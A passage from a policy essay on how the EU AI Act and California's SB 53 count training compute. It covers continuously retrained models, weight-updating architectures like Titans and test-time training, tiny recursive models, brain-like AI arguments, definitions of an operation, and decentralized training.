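But a developer deploys a particular set of weights. Cursor finishes training each version before releasing it, so all the training behind the day-100 weights happened before those weights were deployed. Stopping the count at the first release means treating the product's name, rather than the weights that produce the answers, as the thing deployed. That is hard to reconcile with a law that counts "cumulative" training compute. It makes even less sense for Cursor's method, because Cursor has to release one version to train the next.

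The European Commission's guidelines lead to the same result more simply, because they count the provider's later training toward the same model even after release. The example model therefore crosses the European threshold after 100 days. The guidelines aren't binding, so a provider could argue for the narrower reading in court, but that reading seems the weaker of the two.

California's SB 53 has no such phrase, so the dispute doesn't arise there. The difficulty is deciding what a company intends, because the law's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that "intends to use" enough compute to pass the line. A company with an open-ended plan to add 2 × 10^22 operations a day will eventually pass 10^26, but it would be silly to say that on release day, twelve years earlier, it already intends to. A reasonable interpretation would be based on the compute the company has budgeted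 for.

### When a provider knows it will cross the line

The European two-week notice period starts when a provider learns that its model has passed or will pass 10^25. This suits a model with one large training run. In the example, the pre-training estimate was correct and below the threshold, and no later run is large enough to cross it on its own.

A developer that has fixed its training rate can work out on release day that it will cross the threshold on day 100, so notice is due by day 14. A developer that lets customer traffic determine the rate could claim not to know until it crosses, which would make notice due by day 114. That claim is somewhat reasonable, because if traffic doubles and training grows with it, the model crosses on day 50.

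Still, companies plan their use of chips, so a provider can fairly be said to know once its approved training budget would take the model past the threshold. With a budget that covers the next 90 days, the provider in the example knows on day 10 and has to notify by day 24. The Commission would get 76 days' warning before the crossing instead of a notification two weeks after it. The Act's wording allows this reading, but providers would need a stated planning period to avoid disputes about what they knew and when.

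Early notice also matters because testing takes time. With a new version every five hours, a developer can release nearly 70 versions within the two-week deadline, and about 144 during a month of safety tests. Tests on one version are weak evidence about the last version released that month unless the developer has reason to think the updates don't affect the risks tested.

### When another company makes the updates

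Now suppose that one company trains the model with 8 × 10^24 operations and a different company makes the daily updates. A third of the original compute is 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The updater passes that mark after 133 days if its updates are added together, but never if each is counted separately, because one update is only 0.25 per cent of the original compute. It would not pass the mark with monthly versions either, because each would add only 7.5 per cent.

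The compute used for each update should be added together, because the updates build on one another and the finished model benefits from all of them. Judging each update alone would reward a company for dividing its training into small pieces, which Cursor's method already does for technical reasons.

Adding them together still leaves the gap that the one-third rule creates around 10^25. Between day 100 and day 133, neither company has to notify. The gap could last longer if several companies made the updates in turn. If one company makes them for 100 days and a second takes over for the next 100, the total reaches 1.2 × 10^25, although the first added only 25 per cent to the training compute of the model it received and the second only 20 per cent.

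The same training can count differently depending on who owns the original model. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). If the two companies count as one provider, any operations Cursor adds to a Grok model count from the first update, but operations it adds to Kimi make it a provider only once they exceed a third of those used to train the original model.

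The new owner also has far more chips. In May, Cursor said it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times more total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported ten to twenty times. Even using the lower estimate for Composer 2.5, ten times more compute would be 1.4 × 10^26, so the new model would probably exceed the American threshold before it had any users.

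### Whether to reset the count

If the count never resets, any regularly updated model will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. A regulator could instead restart the count at each new version, or count only the operations within a recent period. The table applies these rules to the example, assuming that all the original training took place just before release and that a new version comes out every 30 days.

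| Rule | Day 100 | Day 200 | Day 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reset | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Reset to zero at each version | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Count the last 365 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Count the last 90 days | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |

A compute count that never resets catches a model that improves steadily through many small updates. It also catches one that has only kept up with new programming libraries, and it includes early training whose effects later updates may have overwritten. An old model could pass 10^25 FLOP just by staying in use, long after better models had replaced it at the frontier. In Europe, its provider could then try to correct the mistake by rebutting the presumption.

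Resetting the count at each version causes errors that nobody is likely to correct. After the first month, the count never gets above 6 × 10^23, however good the model becomes. The provider also decides what to call a version. The original pre-training disappears from the total, although every later version depends on it. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, was a new version of a model that someone else had first trained with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which the count would leave out.

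A rolling window counts only recent training, so it is a poor measure of what a model has learned. With a one-year window, the model in the example is covered from day 100 until its first anniversary and then no longer covered, though it has had more training than ever. With a 90-day window it is never covered, because the total in the window peaks at 9.8 × 10^24. A window does measure how fast a developer is training, which could be a reason to test a model again soon.

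The best rule for classification is probably to count all the operations used to train the current weights, and to subtract operations only when the developer discards the weights they produced. If Cursor went back to Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2.5, the new count would start at 5.8 × 10^24 operations and exclude Composer 2's separate training. Renaming a model would not lower its count. The regulator would need to see which checkpoint each version came from. It would also need to ask whether the discarded model had generated training data for its successor, since the successor could regain some of the discarded model's ability from that data.

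None of these rules helps with a small update that changes a model a great deal. Suppose the developer in the example uses 2 × 10^23 operations, as many as in ten days of routine updates, on reinforcement learning that works as well as DeepSeek's did for R1. The model might more than double its score in competition mathematics, as R1 did, and its total would be 8.2 × 10^24. A regulator relying on the count would hear about the model only after 90 more days of routine updates.

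## Architectures that change their own weights while running

Cursor trains its models in a separate step after collecting users' reactions, so someone can at least log that step. In some experimental designs, the model instead adjusts part of its weights while it reads a user's text, so some of the operations that answer a question also train the model.

### Why ordinary models don't learn from use

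A conversation doesn't change an ordinary language model's weights, so the model can use what a person tells it only while that text is in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

Continuing to train a model on new text can erase older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many skills at once, so a change that reduces the error on new text can increase it on old text. Developers can limit forgetting by mixing in old examples, but this takes more computation and requires knowing which skills are at risk.

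### A memory made of weights

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a language model a small extra neural network as its long-term memory. For each token, the model calculates a key, which works roughly like a label, and a value, the content to store under that label. The memory tries to produce the value from the key, and the model measures the error. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the error fastest. A large gradient means that the token is unlike what the memory already holds, so the researchers call it surprise. The model updates the memory's weights in two steps:

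change = η × previous change − θ × gradient

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + change

The model sets all three factors from the current token. θ controls how strongly the new token affects the memory. η controls how much of the earlier surprise carries over, so that the memory also stores what follows a surprising event. α controls how much of its existing content the memory erases, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The model recalls information by running a query through the memory, which doesn't change it. The layers that produce the keys and values stay fixed during use.

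The team built Titans models with 170 million to 760 million weights and trained them on up to 30 billion tokens. In tests of finding a fact hidden in a long text, Titans handled more than 2 million tokens and was more accurate than the comparison models. *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning from recorded data, credits the forgetting and carry-over terms with improving on earlier designs of this kind. Outsiders had trouble checking the Titans results. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

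### Parts that update at different speeds

Hope, the model in *Nested Learning*, combines a version of Titans with a chain of blocks that update their weights at different intervals. One block might update every 500 tokens and the next every 2,000. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it. The fast block can also partly recover it, because training links the blocks' starting weights.

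To test for forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context window. An ordinary model did much worse when it learned them one after the other than when it learned each separately. Hope with three extra memory levels lost far less and almost matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately.

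Other results are mixed. The table compares models that the team trained from scratch.

| Test | Ordinary transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning (average, 1.3 billion weights) | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding a number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Finding the right line among similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Recalling facts from documents (FDA) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

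Hope reasons better than an ordinary transformer but is much worse at finding exact details. This is because Hope compresses what it reads, while a transformer keeps a separate record of every token in its window. A variant of Hope with full attention finds details about as well as the transformer.

The blocks that update at different speeds also explain little of Hope's lead in reasoning. Removing them lowered the average reasoning score only from 58.1 to 57.3. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to forget some things to store others.

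### Training on the text being read

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use a more standard model and keep training it on whatever it is reading. Their model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. For anything earlier, it relies on changes to its weights:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
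2. It compares the predictions with the actual tokens, as in pre-training.
3. It adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers to reduce the error.
4. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

The model updates its weights about once for every 1,000 tokens it reads, so a 128,000-token document causes about 128 updates. It also trains on its own answer after every 1,000 tokens it writes. To limit forgetting, each layer that changes has a second set of weights that stays fixed.

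The method needs preparation during the original training. Tandon and colleagues let the model update itself on each practice text, then adjusted its starting weights so that these updates would work better. In a small trial without this preparation, learning while reading barely helped. So the ability to learn during use comes largely from training before release, which the existing thresholds do count.

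The model had 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens. Measured by its error in predicting text, it used longer texts as well as a model with full attention, and it was 2.7 times faster on texts of 128,000 tokens. Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee more skill, as the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama showed.

### A model that writes its own training examples

SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), makes larger and less frequent changes. The model reads a task and writes a "self-edit" containing training data and settings for a training run. A program then uses the self-edit to train a copy of the model.

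The researchers tested this with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on tasks that give only a few examples. During preparation, the model wrote 15 self-edits for each task. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and rewarded the self-edits whose copies answered a new question correctly. After this preparation, 72.5 per cent of the model's self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20 per cent. Without any self-edit, the model got none right. A best-case version of test-time training did better than SEAL.

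*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) extends the work to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. It notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes how the model runs or improves the software around it. Both studies limit self-edits to training data and settings. A more general version could combine further training with improvements to the surrounding software in a single step, though current laws count only the training.

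### Far below the frontier

The parameter formula gives a rough idea of the scale of the largest models that these researchers trained from scratch.

| Design | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million | 30 billion | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1 part in 73,000 |
| Hope | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 7.8 × 10^20 | 1 part in 13,000 |
| Test-time training | 3 billion | 164 billion | 3.0 × 10^21 | 1 part in 3,400 |

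The figure for test-time training is somewhat low because the formula leaves out the special preparation. Even so, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 1,100 times as many operations, and GPT-6 Astra's training probably took more than 30,000 times as many. Behrouz and colleagues also converted existing Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights to Hope's design by training them on 15 billion more tokens, which added about 7.2 × 10^20 operations for the larger one.

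Hope's lead over an ordinary transformer in reasoning grew from 2.2 points at 760 million weights to 4.7 at 1.3 billion. That is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to predict the lead at a hundred times the scale. None of these results shows that a frontier model could learn reliably this way, so the legal problem is still hypothetical.

### Where training and inference overlap

As in the parameter formula, each token takes about two operations per active weight to process and about four more per weight to update. If only part of the model changes:

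operations per token ≈ 2 × active weights + 4 × changing weights

This slightly undercounts the operations in designs like that of Tandon and colleagues, where the error also passes through some fixed weights. Erben and colleagues count four operations in total for each such weight, instead of six.

Suppose a model has 37 billion active weights, like DeepSeek-V3, and 3.7 billion of them change during use. A very large service processes 10^13 tokens a day, ten times as many as the popular service described earlier. The updates take 4 × 3.7 billion × 10^13 operations a day, or about 1.5 × 10^23. If all copies of the model count as one, the updates alone pass 10^25 operations in about 68 days.

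That figure leaves out the forward pass, the calculation that produces the model's predictions. In ordinary training the forward pass counts, because calculating the error requires a prediction. Here the same forward pass also answers the user, so a provider could reasonably call it inference.

| What counts | Operations a day | Days to 10^25 | Days if V3's pre-training counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
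| Updates only | 1.5 × 10^23 | 68 | 45 |
| Updates and the forward pass through the changing weights | 2.2 × 10^23 | 45 | 30 |
| Updates and the whole forward pass | 8.9 × 10^23 | 11 | 8 |

Measuring the chips can't settle which row is right, because the same operations both train the model and run it. Erben and colleagues' rule covers updates to the final weights but not computation during use, and a model that keeps changing has no final weights.

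It is also hard to decide what counts as a weight update. Tandon and colleagues show that linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less compute, is mathematically a simple form of learning while reading. A rule that counts every such update as training would mean that some models are being trained with every question, even though nobody thinks of them as learning during use. But if no such updates count, a developer could keep its training out of the total by moving it into the running model.

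A more useful distinction is whether the change lasts. Behrouz and colleagues note that what a model learns through test-time training disappears once the context is removed. If a service restores the original weights after each conversation, the updates act as temporary memory, and their compute shouldn't count toward the model's training total. If the service saves the new weights for later conversations, the updates are hard to distinguish from ordinary further training.

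Even lasting updates can fade. If α in the Titans formula stayed at 0.001, about 37 per cent of what the memory held would remain after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. A count of training compute over 68 days would then consist almost entirely of training whose effect on the weights had disappeared. In practice α varies with the text, so applying a fixed discount to the count would not correct for this.

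### One model or a million

A single user's copy would not come close to the threshold on its own. With heavy use of 10 million tokens a day, its updates take 1.5 × 10^17 operations a day and would need about 185,000 years to reach 10^25. The service in the example has a million such users, and whether it crosses the threshold depends on what happens to their copies. Each total in the table includes V3's pre-training.

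| Arrangement | Count after 68 days |
|---|---|
| Weights reset after each conversation | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Each user keeps a separate copy | 3.3 × 10^24 for each copy |
| All users update one shared set of weights | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Separate copies, merged on day 68 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Each copy's training compute should be counted separately, because no copy benefits from what the others learn. Adding it up across copies would mostly measure the number of users, as adding up inference compute does. Yet the European Commission's rule that everything built on one pre-training run is the same model could, if read literally, combine the compute of a million copies that have nothing else in common.

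The case is easier when all users share one set of weights. Every user's text then changes the model that everyone else uses, much as in Cursor's central retraining, so all the updates count toward the model's training compute.

Merging is harder to monitor. Under the rule Erben and colleagues suggest for merged models, the total would jump from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 on the day of the merge. But averaging the changing weights of a million copies takes only about 3.7 × 10^15 additions, which one H100 could perform in about four seconds at full speed, so a regulator watching for large training runs would miss the merge.

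The jump may also overstate the gain in ability. Erben and colleagues note that merging generally brings diminishing returns, and a million users who ask similar questions would teach their copies much the same things. Small merges add little to the count. If a company regularly merged the copies of 1,000 equally heavy users, its model would take about 124 years to reach 10^25.

California's SB 53 counts modifications that "the developer applies", so a developer could argue that its users cause the updates by supplying the text. That argument is weak when the developer designed the learning rule and runs the machines, but stronger when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

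### When the provider should notify

Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider of a continuously trained model should give notice when it commits to a training method with which it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. If that period were 90 days, the provider in the example would give notice when it decided to let all users update one set of weights, because it would expect to cross the threshold in 45 days.

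As with Cursor's kind of retraining, the forecast depends on traffic. With half as many tokens, the model would cross the threshold in 91 days, and the provider wouldn't have to notify yet. For separate copies, deciding to merge them should also trigger notification, because the provider then knows what the new total will be.

The proposal covers the timing, but a regulator would still have to decide which copies to group together. That requires knowing how long each copy keeps its changes, which copies exchange them, and how often the provider merges them. A total number of operations doesn't include this information. Copies could also share what they learn as written notes instead of weights, and then the count wouldn't rise.

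## Tiny recursive models and brain-like designs: does compute predict capability across architectures?

Titans and Hope are research models, clearly not frontier models. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is far smaller, with 7 million weights, yet it beat several leading language models of 2025 on puzzles meant to test reasoning.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung built TRM as a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports these percentage scores on public puzzles from the two older ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use static grids instead of games.

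| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Not published | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |

Training TRM for these puzzles took four H100s about three days, which is at most 1.0 × 10^21 operations at the chips' full 16-bit speed, or a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. R1's training took at least 3,300 times as much compute as TRM's. The TRM paper won first place in that year's ARC Prize paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But large models kept the lead, with Grok 4 already well ahead of TRM and GPT-5.2 later solving 52.9 per cent of the non-public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

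### How TRM works

TRM applies the same two layers of weights repeatedly. It keeps the question, its current answer, and a set of numbers that store intermediate results.

1. The network updates its notes six times, using the question, the answer and the previous notes.
2. It updates the answer once, using the notes.
3. It repeats both steps twice more, which makes 21 passes through the network in all. This is one improvement step.
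4. It takes up to 16 improvement steps, each starting from the answer and notes that the last one left.

During training, the computer measures the error after every improvement step, so the network learns to improve an answer that is still partly wrong. TRM also solves about 1,000 recoloured, rotated, flipped or shifted versions of each ARC puzzle and picks the most common answers.

TRM did worse with a bigger network. After training on only 1,000 puzzles, a two-layer version solved 87.4 per cent of very hard Sudokus. A four-layer version that made half as many updates to its notes solved 79.5 per cent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise such small datasets, but says she has no theory to support this.

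TRM is also extremely narrow. Each network was trained on one type of puzzle (Sudokus, mazes or ARC puzzles) and can't do anything else. The version without attention solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudokus but none of the mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3 per cent of the mazes but only 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus. R1 and o3-mini scored zero on both, but unlike TRM, they hadn't trained on 1,000 examples of each.

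The ARC comparison is uneven for a similar reason. TRM trains on the solved examples that come with the puzzles it will be scored on, and learns a separate label for each puzzle. A language model gets those examples only in its prompt.

### Where HRM's score came from

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined HRM, whose developers had credited its brain-inspired design, in which a slow network plans and a fast one works out details. On puzzles that aren't available online, HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with the 41 per cent its developers had reported on public ones. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2 per cent. ARC Prize then changed one part at a time:

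- An ordinary transformer of the same size, in the same training setup, came within about 5 points of HRM.
- Letting the model revise its answer once added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score.
- Training only on examples from the 400 scored puzzles, without the 560 others in the original training set, still gave 31 per cent on the public test.

So the two-speed design contributed little. Most of the score came from repeated revision and from training on the puzzles HRM was tested on. ARC Prize concludes that HRM essentially learns each puzzle at test time, storing a small program for it in the weights. In the official test, training and solving happened in a single run, which cost $148.50 for 100 puzzles.

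TRM uses the same approach, so the finding probably applies to it too. Both models are good evidence that a score on one kind of task can't be predicted from compute when the methods differ. Neither is evidence that a tiny network can match a general one, and neither fits the European definition of a general-purpose model or California's definition of a foundation model.

### What compute predicts well

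Compute predicts average performance well when a developer keeps the method fixed. Meta's forecasts for Llama 3.1 405B were close even though they extended a curve to more than 3,000 times as much compute. Performance on single tasks is much harder to predict, as GPT-3's sudden improvement in arithmetic showed. When methods differ, compute can fail to predict even average performance. DeepSeek-V3, for example, beat Llama on most tests with far less compute.

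Whether predictions carry over to a new architecture depends on the slope of its scaling curve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured these slopes by training small models of several designs, including the LSTM (a standard design for language before transformers) and a transformer with its components returned to roughly their 2017 form.

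For each design, they fitted a curve in which the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of compute:

avoidable loss = a × compute^(−b)

If two designs have the same b, the better one saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If the newer design has a larger b, the saving grows with scale:

saving ∝ compute^(1 − b_old / b_new)

The modern and older transformers had nearly the same b, so the improvements to components after 2017 reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM had a smaller b. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. A regulator who had calibrated a threshold on LSTMs could not have used a single conversion factor to adjust it for transformers.

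### Gains that appear only at large scale

This result changes how to interpret estimates of the rate of efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues could test or find in the literature together accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

They explain most of the difference by extending their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

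| Change | Saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements, which help equally at all scales | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The first two changes save much less at small scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain from better algorithms might be only about twentyfold, less than the gain from better chips over ten years. If this is right, a small developer can't expect its own models to improve at the published yearly rate. Large developers have gained the most from better methods, which supports using the size of a training run to identify the strongest models.

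The figure for transformers is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million weights. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multiples are uncertain. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which greatly improved R1 with little compute. A small developer can also copy a larger one's model by distillation, regardless of progress in its own algorithms.

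*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs and illustrates it with an extreme case:

capability = min(algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

In this formula, better algorithms help only until their quality matches the available compute. After that, a developer needs more chips to benefit from further improvements. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because their employers were building ever larger models. In that case, a shortage of chips or a strict limit on large training runs might lead them to look for methods that work at small scale, and the historical pattern would be a poor guide to what they would find.

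Measured progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year over LSTMs but stays at a factor of two over ordinary transformers. Any threshold adjusted for efficiency would therefore need a specified baseline.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known case against fixed compute thresholds in 2024. Ansari quotes her as calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

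Part of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking larger ones. She notes, for example, that Falcon 180B, from 2023, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, released the following year. Falcon's training used 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the parameter formula. Llama's used about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The Llama model therefore had 4 per cent of Falcon's weights but used 19 per cent of its training compute. This makes her example a stronger argument against thresholds based on model size than against thresholds based on compute, though a fivefold reduction in compute in under a year is still large.

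The usual reply is that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both. On that view, Falcon and Llama 3 8B aren't a problem, because a threshold of 10^25 operations correctly leaves out both, and neither was among the most capable models of its time.

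A fixed compute threshold does become less selective over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also defends compute as a first filter, but its median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

The reply works against scattered exceptions but is weaker against a change of architecture. If a new design needed a thousandth of the compute, even the strongest models built with it would fall below the threshold, and regulators would have to find each one by other means.

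### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects such a change. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that a future kind of AI could reach human-level ability after training from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. This is conjecture. Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes says the estimate rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. His argument has four premises:

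- Language models will never reach general human ability, however much developers improve them.
- The human cortex is roughly one learning algorithm repeated many times, and it starts with almost no knowledge.
- That algorithm is fairly simple, because the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome.
- Once researchers understand it, they can run it on ordinary chips without simulating every neuron.

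Byrnes's compute estimate comes from his earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Joe Carlsmith's estimate, in a report for Open Philanthropy, that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that each is equivalent to 1 to 100 operations. Byrnes argues for the lower end of both ranges and considers 10^14 operations a second more than enough. A high-end gaming graphics card from 2022 can perform about 8 × 10^13. He gave a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC of early 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed.

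Thirty years at 10^14 operations a second comes to 9.5 × 10^22 operations, just below the European Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. At the top of Carlsmith's ranges, the total is 9.5 × 10^25, almost at the American threshold. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts a 30-year human "training run" at 10^23 to 10^25 operations and predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4. It adds that brains move far more data in and out of memory than graphics cards do for the same number of operations, so a card that can do enough operations per second might still be too slow.

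One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. At the prices used earlier, 10^23 operations cost between 70,000 and 145,000 dollars, which many university groups can afford. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can take a long time to find, and that the brain is proof that this one exists. The brain is proof that some physical system learns this way, but not that the algorithm is simple or that people will find it soon. Evolution may have built much useful structure into the brain before birth. Byrnes doubts that this structure is more than a small team could work out by trial and error, but this is one of the least certain parts of his case.

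Gundlach and colleagues' results are also evidence against Byrnes's view, though not decisive evidence. The largest known architectural gain grew with compute, so a small group might see little benefit from a better design until it could afford large runs. Byrnes answers that language models have a long record of improvements because they depend on data and compute, and that this pattern wouldn't apply to a brain-like design.

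If Byrnes is right, compute thresholds fail completely. A gaming card running at full speed for a year performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. A threshold low enough to cover that would also cover the 3-billion-weight research model that Tandon and colleagues trained. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such systems, and thinks monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. His argument is too speculative to justify abandoning thresholds now, but it is a reason not to treat a low operation count as proof of safety.

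### What counts as an operation

Comparisons between architectures also depend on everyone counting the same operations. The EU's AI Act refers to floating-point operations, while California also counts integer operations. The difference hardly matters for current models, but it could for networks like BitNet, which restrict their weights to very few values.

Suppose every weight is either +1 or −1. Multiplying by such a weight only keeps or flips a sign, so making a prediction takes one addition per weight instead of a multiplication and an addition. If the numbers being added are integers, that step involves no floating-point arithmetic. Adjusting the weights still needs finer numbers, at the usual four floating-point operations per weight. For a run that the parameter formula puts at 1.2 × 10^25:

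| What counts | Operations per weight for each token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The usual formula | 6 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Integer and floating-point operations performed | 5 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Floating-point operations only | 4 | 8 × 10^24 |

The Commission's guidelines treat all number formats alike, which suggests the Commission would reject the last row, but a provider could cite the Act's wording.

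California's SB 53 is worded more broadly but leaves a different gap, because it doesn't define an operation. If the inputs are binary as well as the weights, a chip can combine 64 inputs with 64 weights in three instructions, which compare the bits, count the matches and add the result to a running total. These replace 128 multiplications and additions, so a developer could argue that the work counts as either 3 operations or 128. For now this applies mainly to running models, because training them still relies on more precise arithmetic.

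Some experimental hardware has no separate operations to count. An analogue chip can multiply by passing a current through a resistor, and add by joining wires. A regulator could ask how many digital operations would do the same work, but the answer depends on how closely the digital version has to match. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Software that imitated it well enough to play games ran on 25-megahertz PCs, while software meant to imitate it perfectly struggled on a 3-gigahertz machine, which is 120 times faster than those PCs.

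A better rule would count every multiplication and addition in the mathematical description of the model, including each reuse of a weight, whatever hardware performs them. The total would be the same for a binary network, an analogue chip or ordinary hardware. TRM passes each token through its network 21 times in one improvement step and calculates adjustments for the last seven passes, or about 70 operations per weight. The standard formula assumes six, so it would undercount TRM's training by a factor of nearly 12.

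The rule would be hardest to apply to a chip that imitates neurons, unless its designers could state what each signal computes. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 1 to 100 operations per signal, a training run of 10^25 signals could be anywhere from ten times below the American threshold to ten times above it.

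## Models trained across many owners' machines

Even with an agreed definition of an operation, someone still has to add the operations up, which is harder when the chips have many owners. Three companies contributed to Cursor's model, and a regulator could ask each of them for records. But some groups now train a single model over the internet on the computers of anyone who joins, including people who give only a username.

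### Which runs were really spread out

Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for this kind of training, finished its first large model in November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which has 10 billion weights and learned from 1 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives 6 × 10^22 operations. Thirty companies and individuals on three continents lent the chips. Up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s, were connected at once.

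Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI, took about eight times as much computation by the same formula. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Prime Intellect had approved its contributors in advance, but anyone with the right hardware could join this run, and at least 70 participants did. The true number may be higher, because the researchers counted accounts and an account can change hands. Each participant was expected to bring at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which home computers don't have.

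Prime Intellect's later models are less clear examples. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes giving an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B, more reinforcement learning. Outsiders' machines generated the model's attempts at problems, and a central cluster updated the weights. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model by the Chinese company Z.ai further on a single cluster of 512 chips, so INTELLECT-3's good scores are no evidence about training over the internet.

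Large companies also split training runs between their own data centres, a practice that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as separate. Epoch AI has sketched one such run, which would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Even for a run that large, one company would hold all the records.

### How separate machines train one model

In ordinary training, chips exchange their weight adjustments several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Home connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

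DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and others published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the text. In INTELLECT-1 this lasted 100 steps, or about 38 minutes.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and shares the difference.
4. The sites average these differences and apply the result to the starting weights.

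new weights = old weights − α × average difference

When α is 1, the new weights are the average of the weights the sites arrived at. In INTELLECT-1, the last step also carried over some of the previous change.

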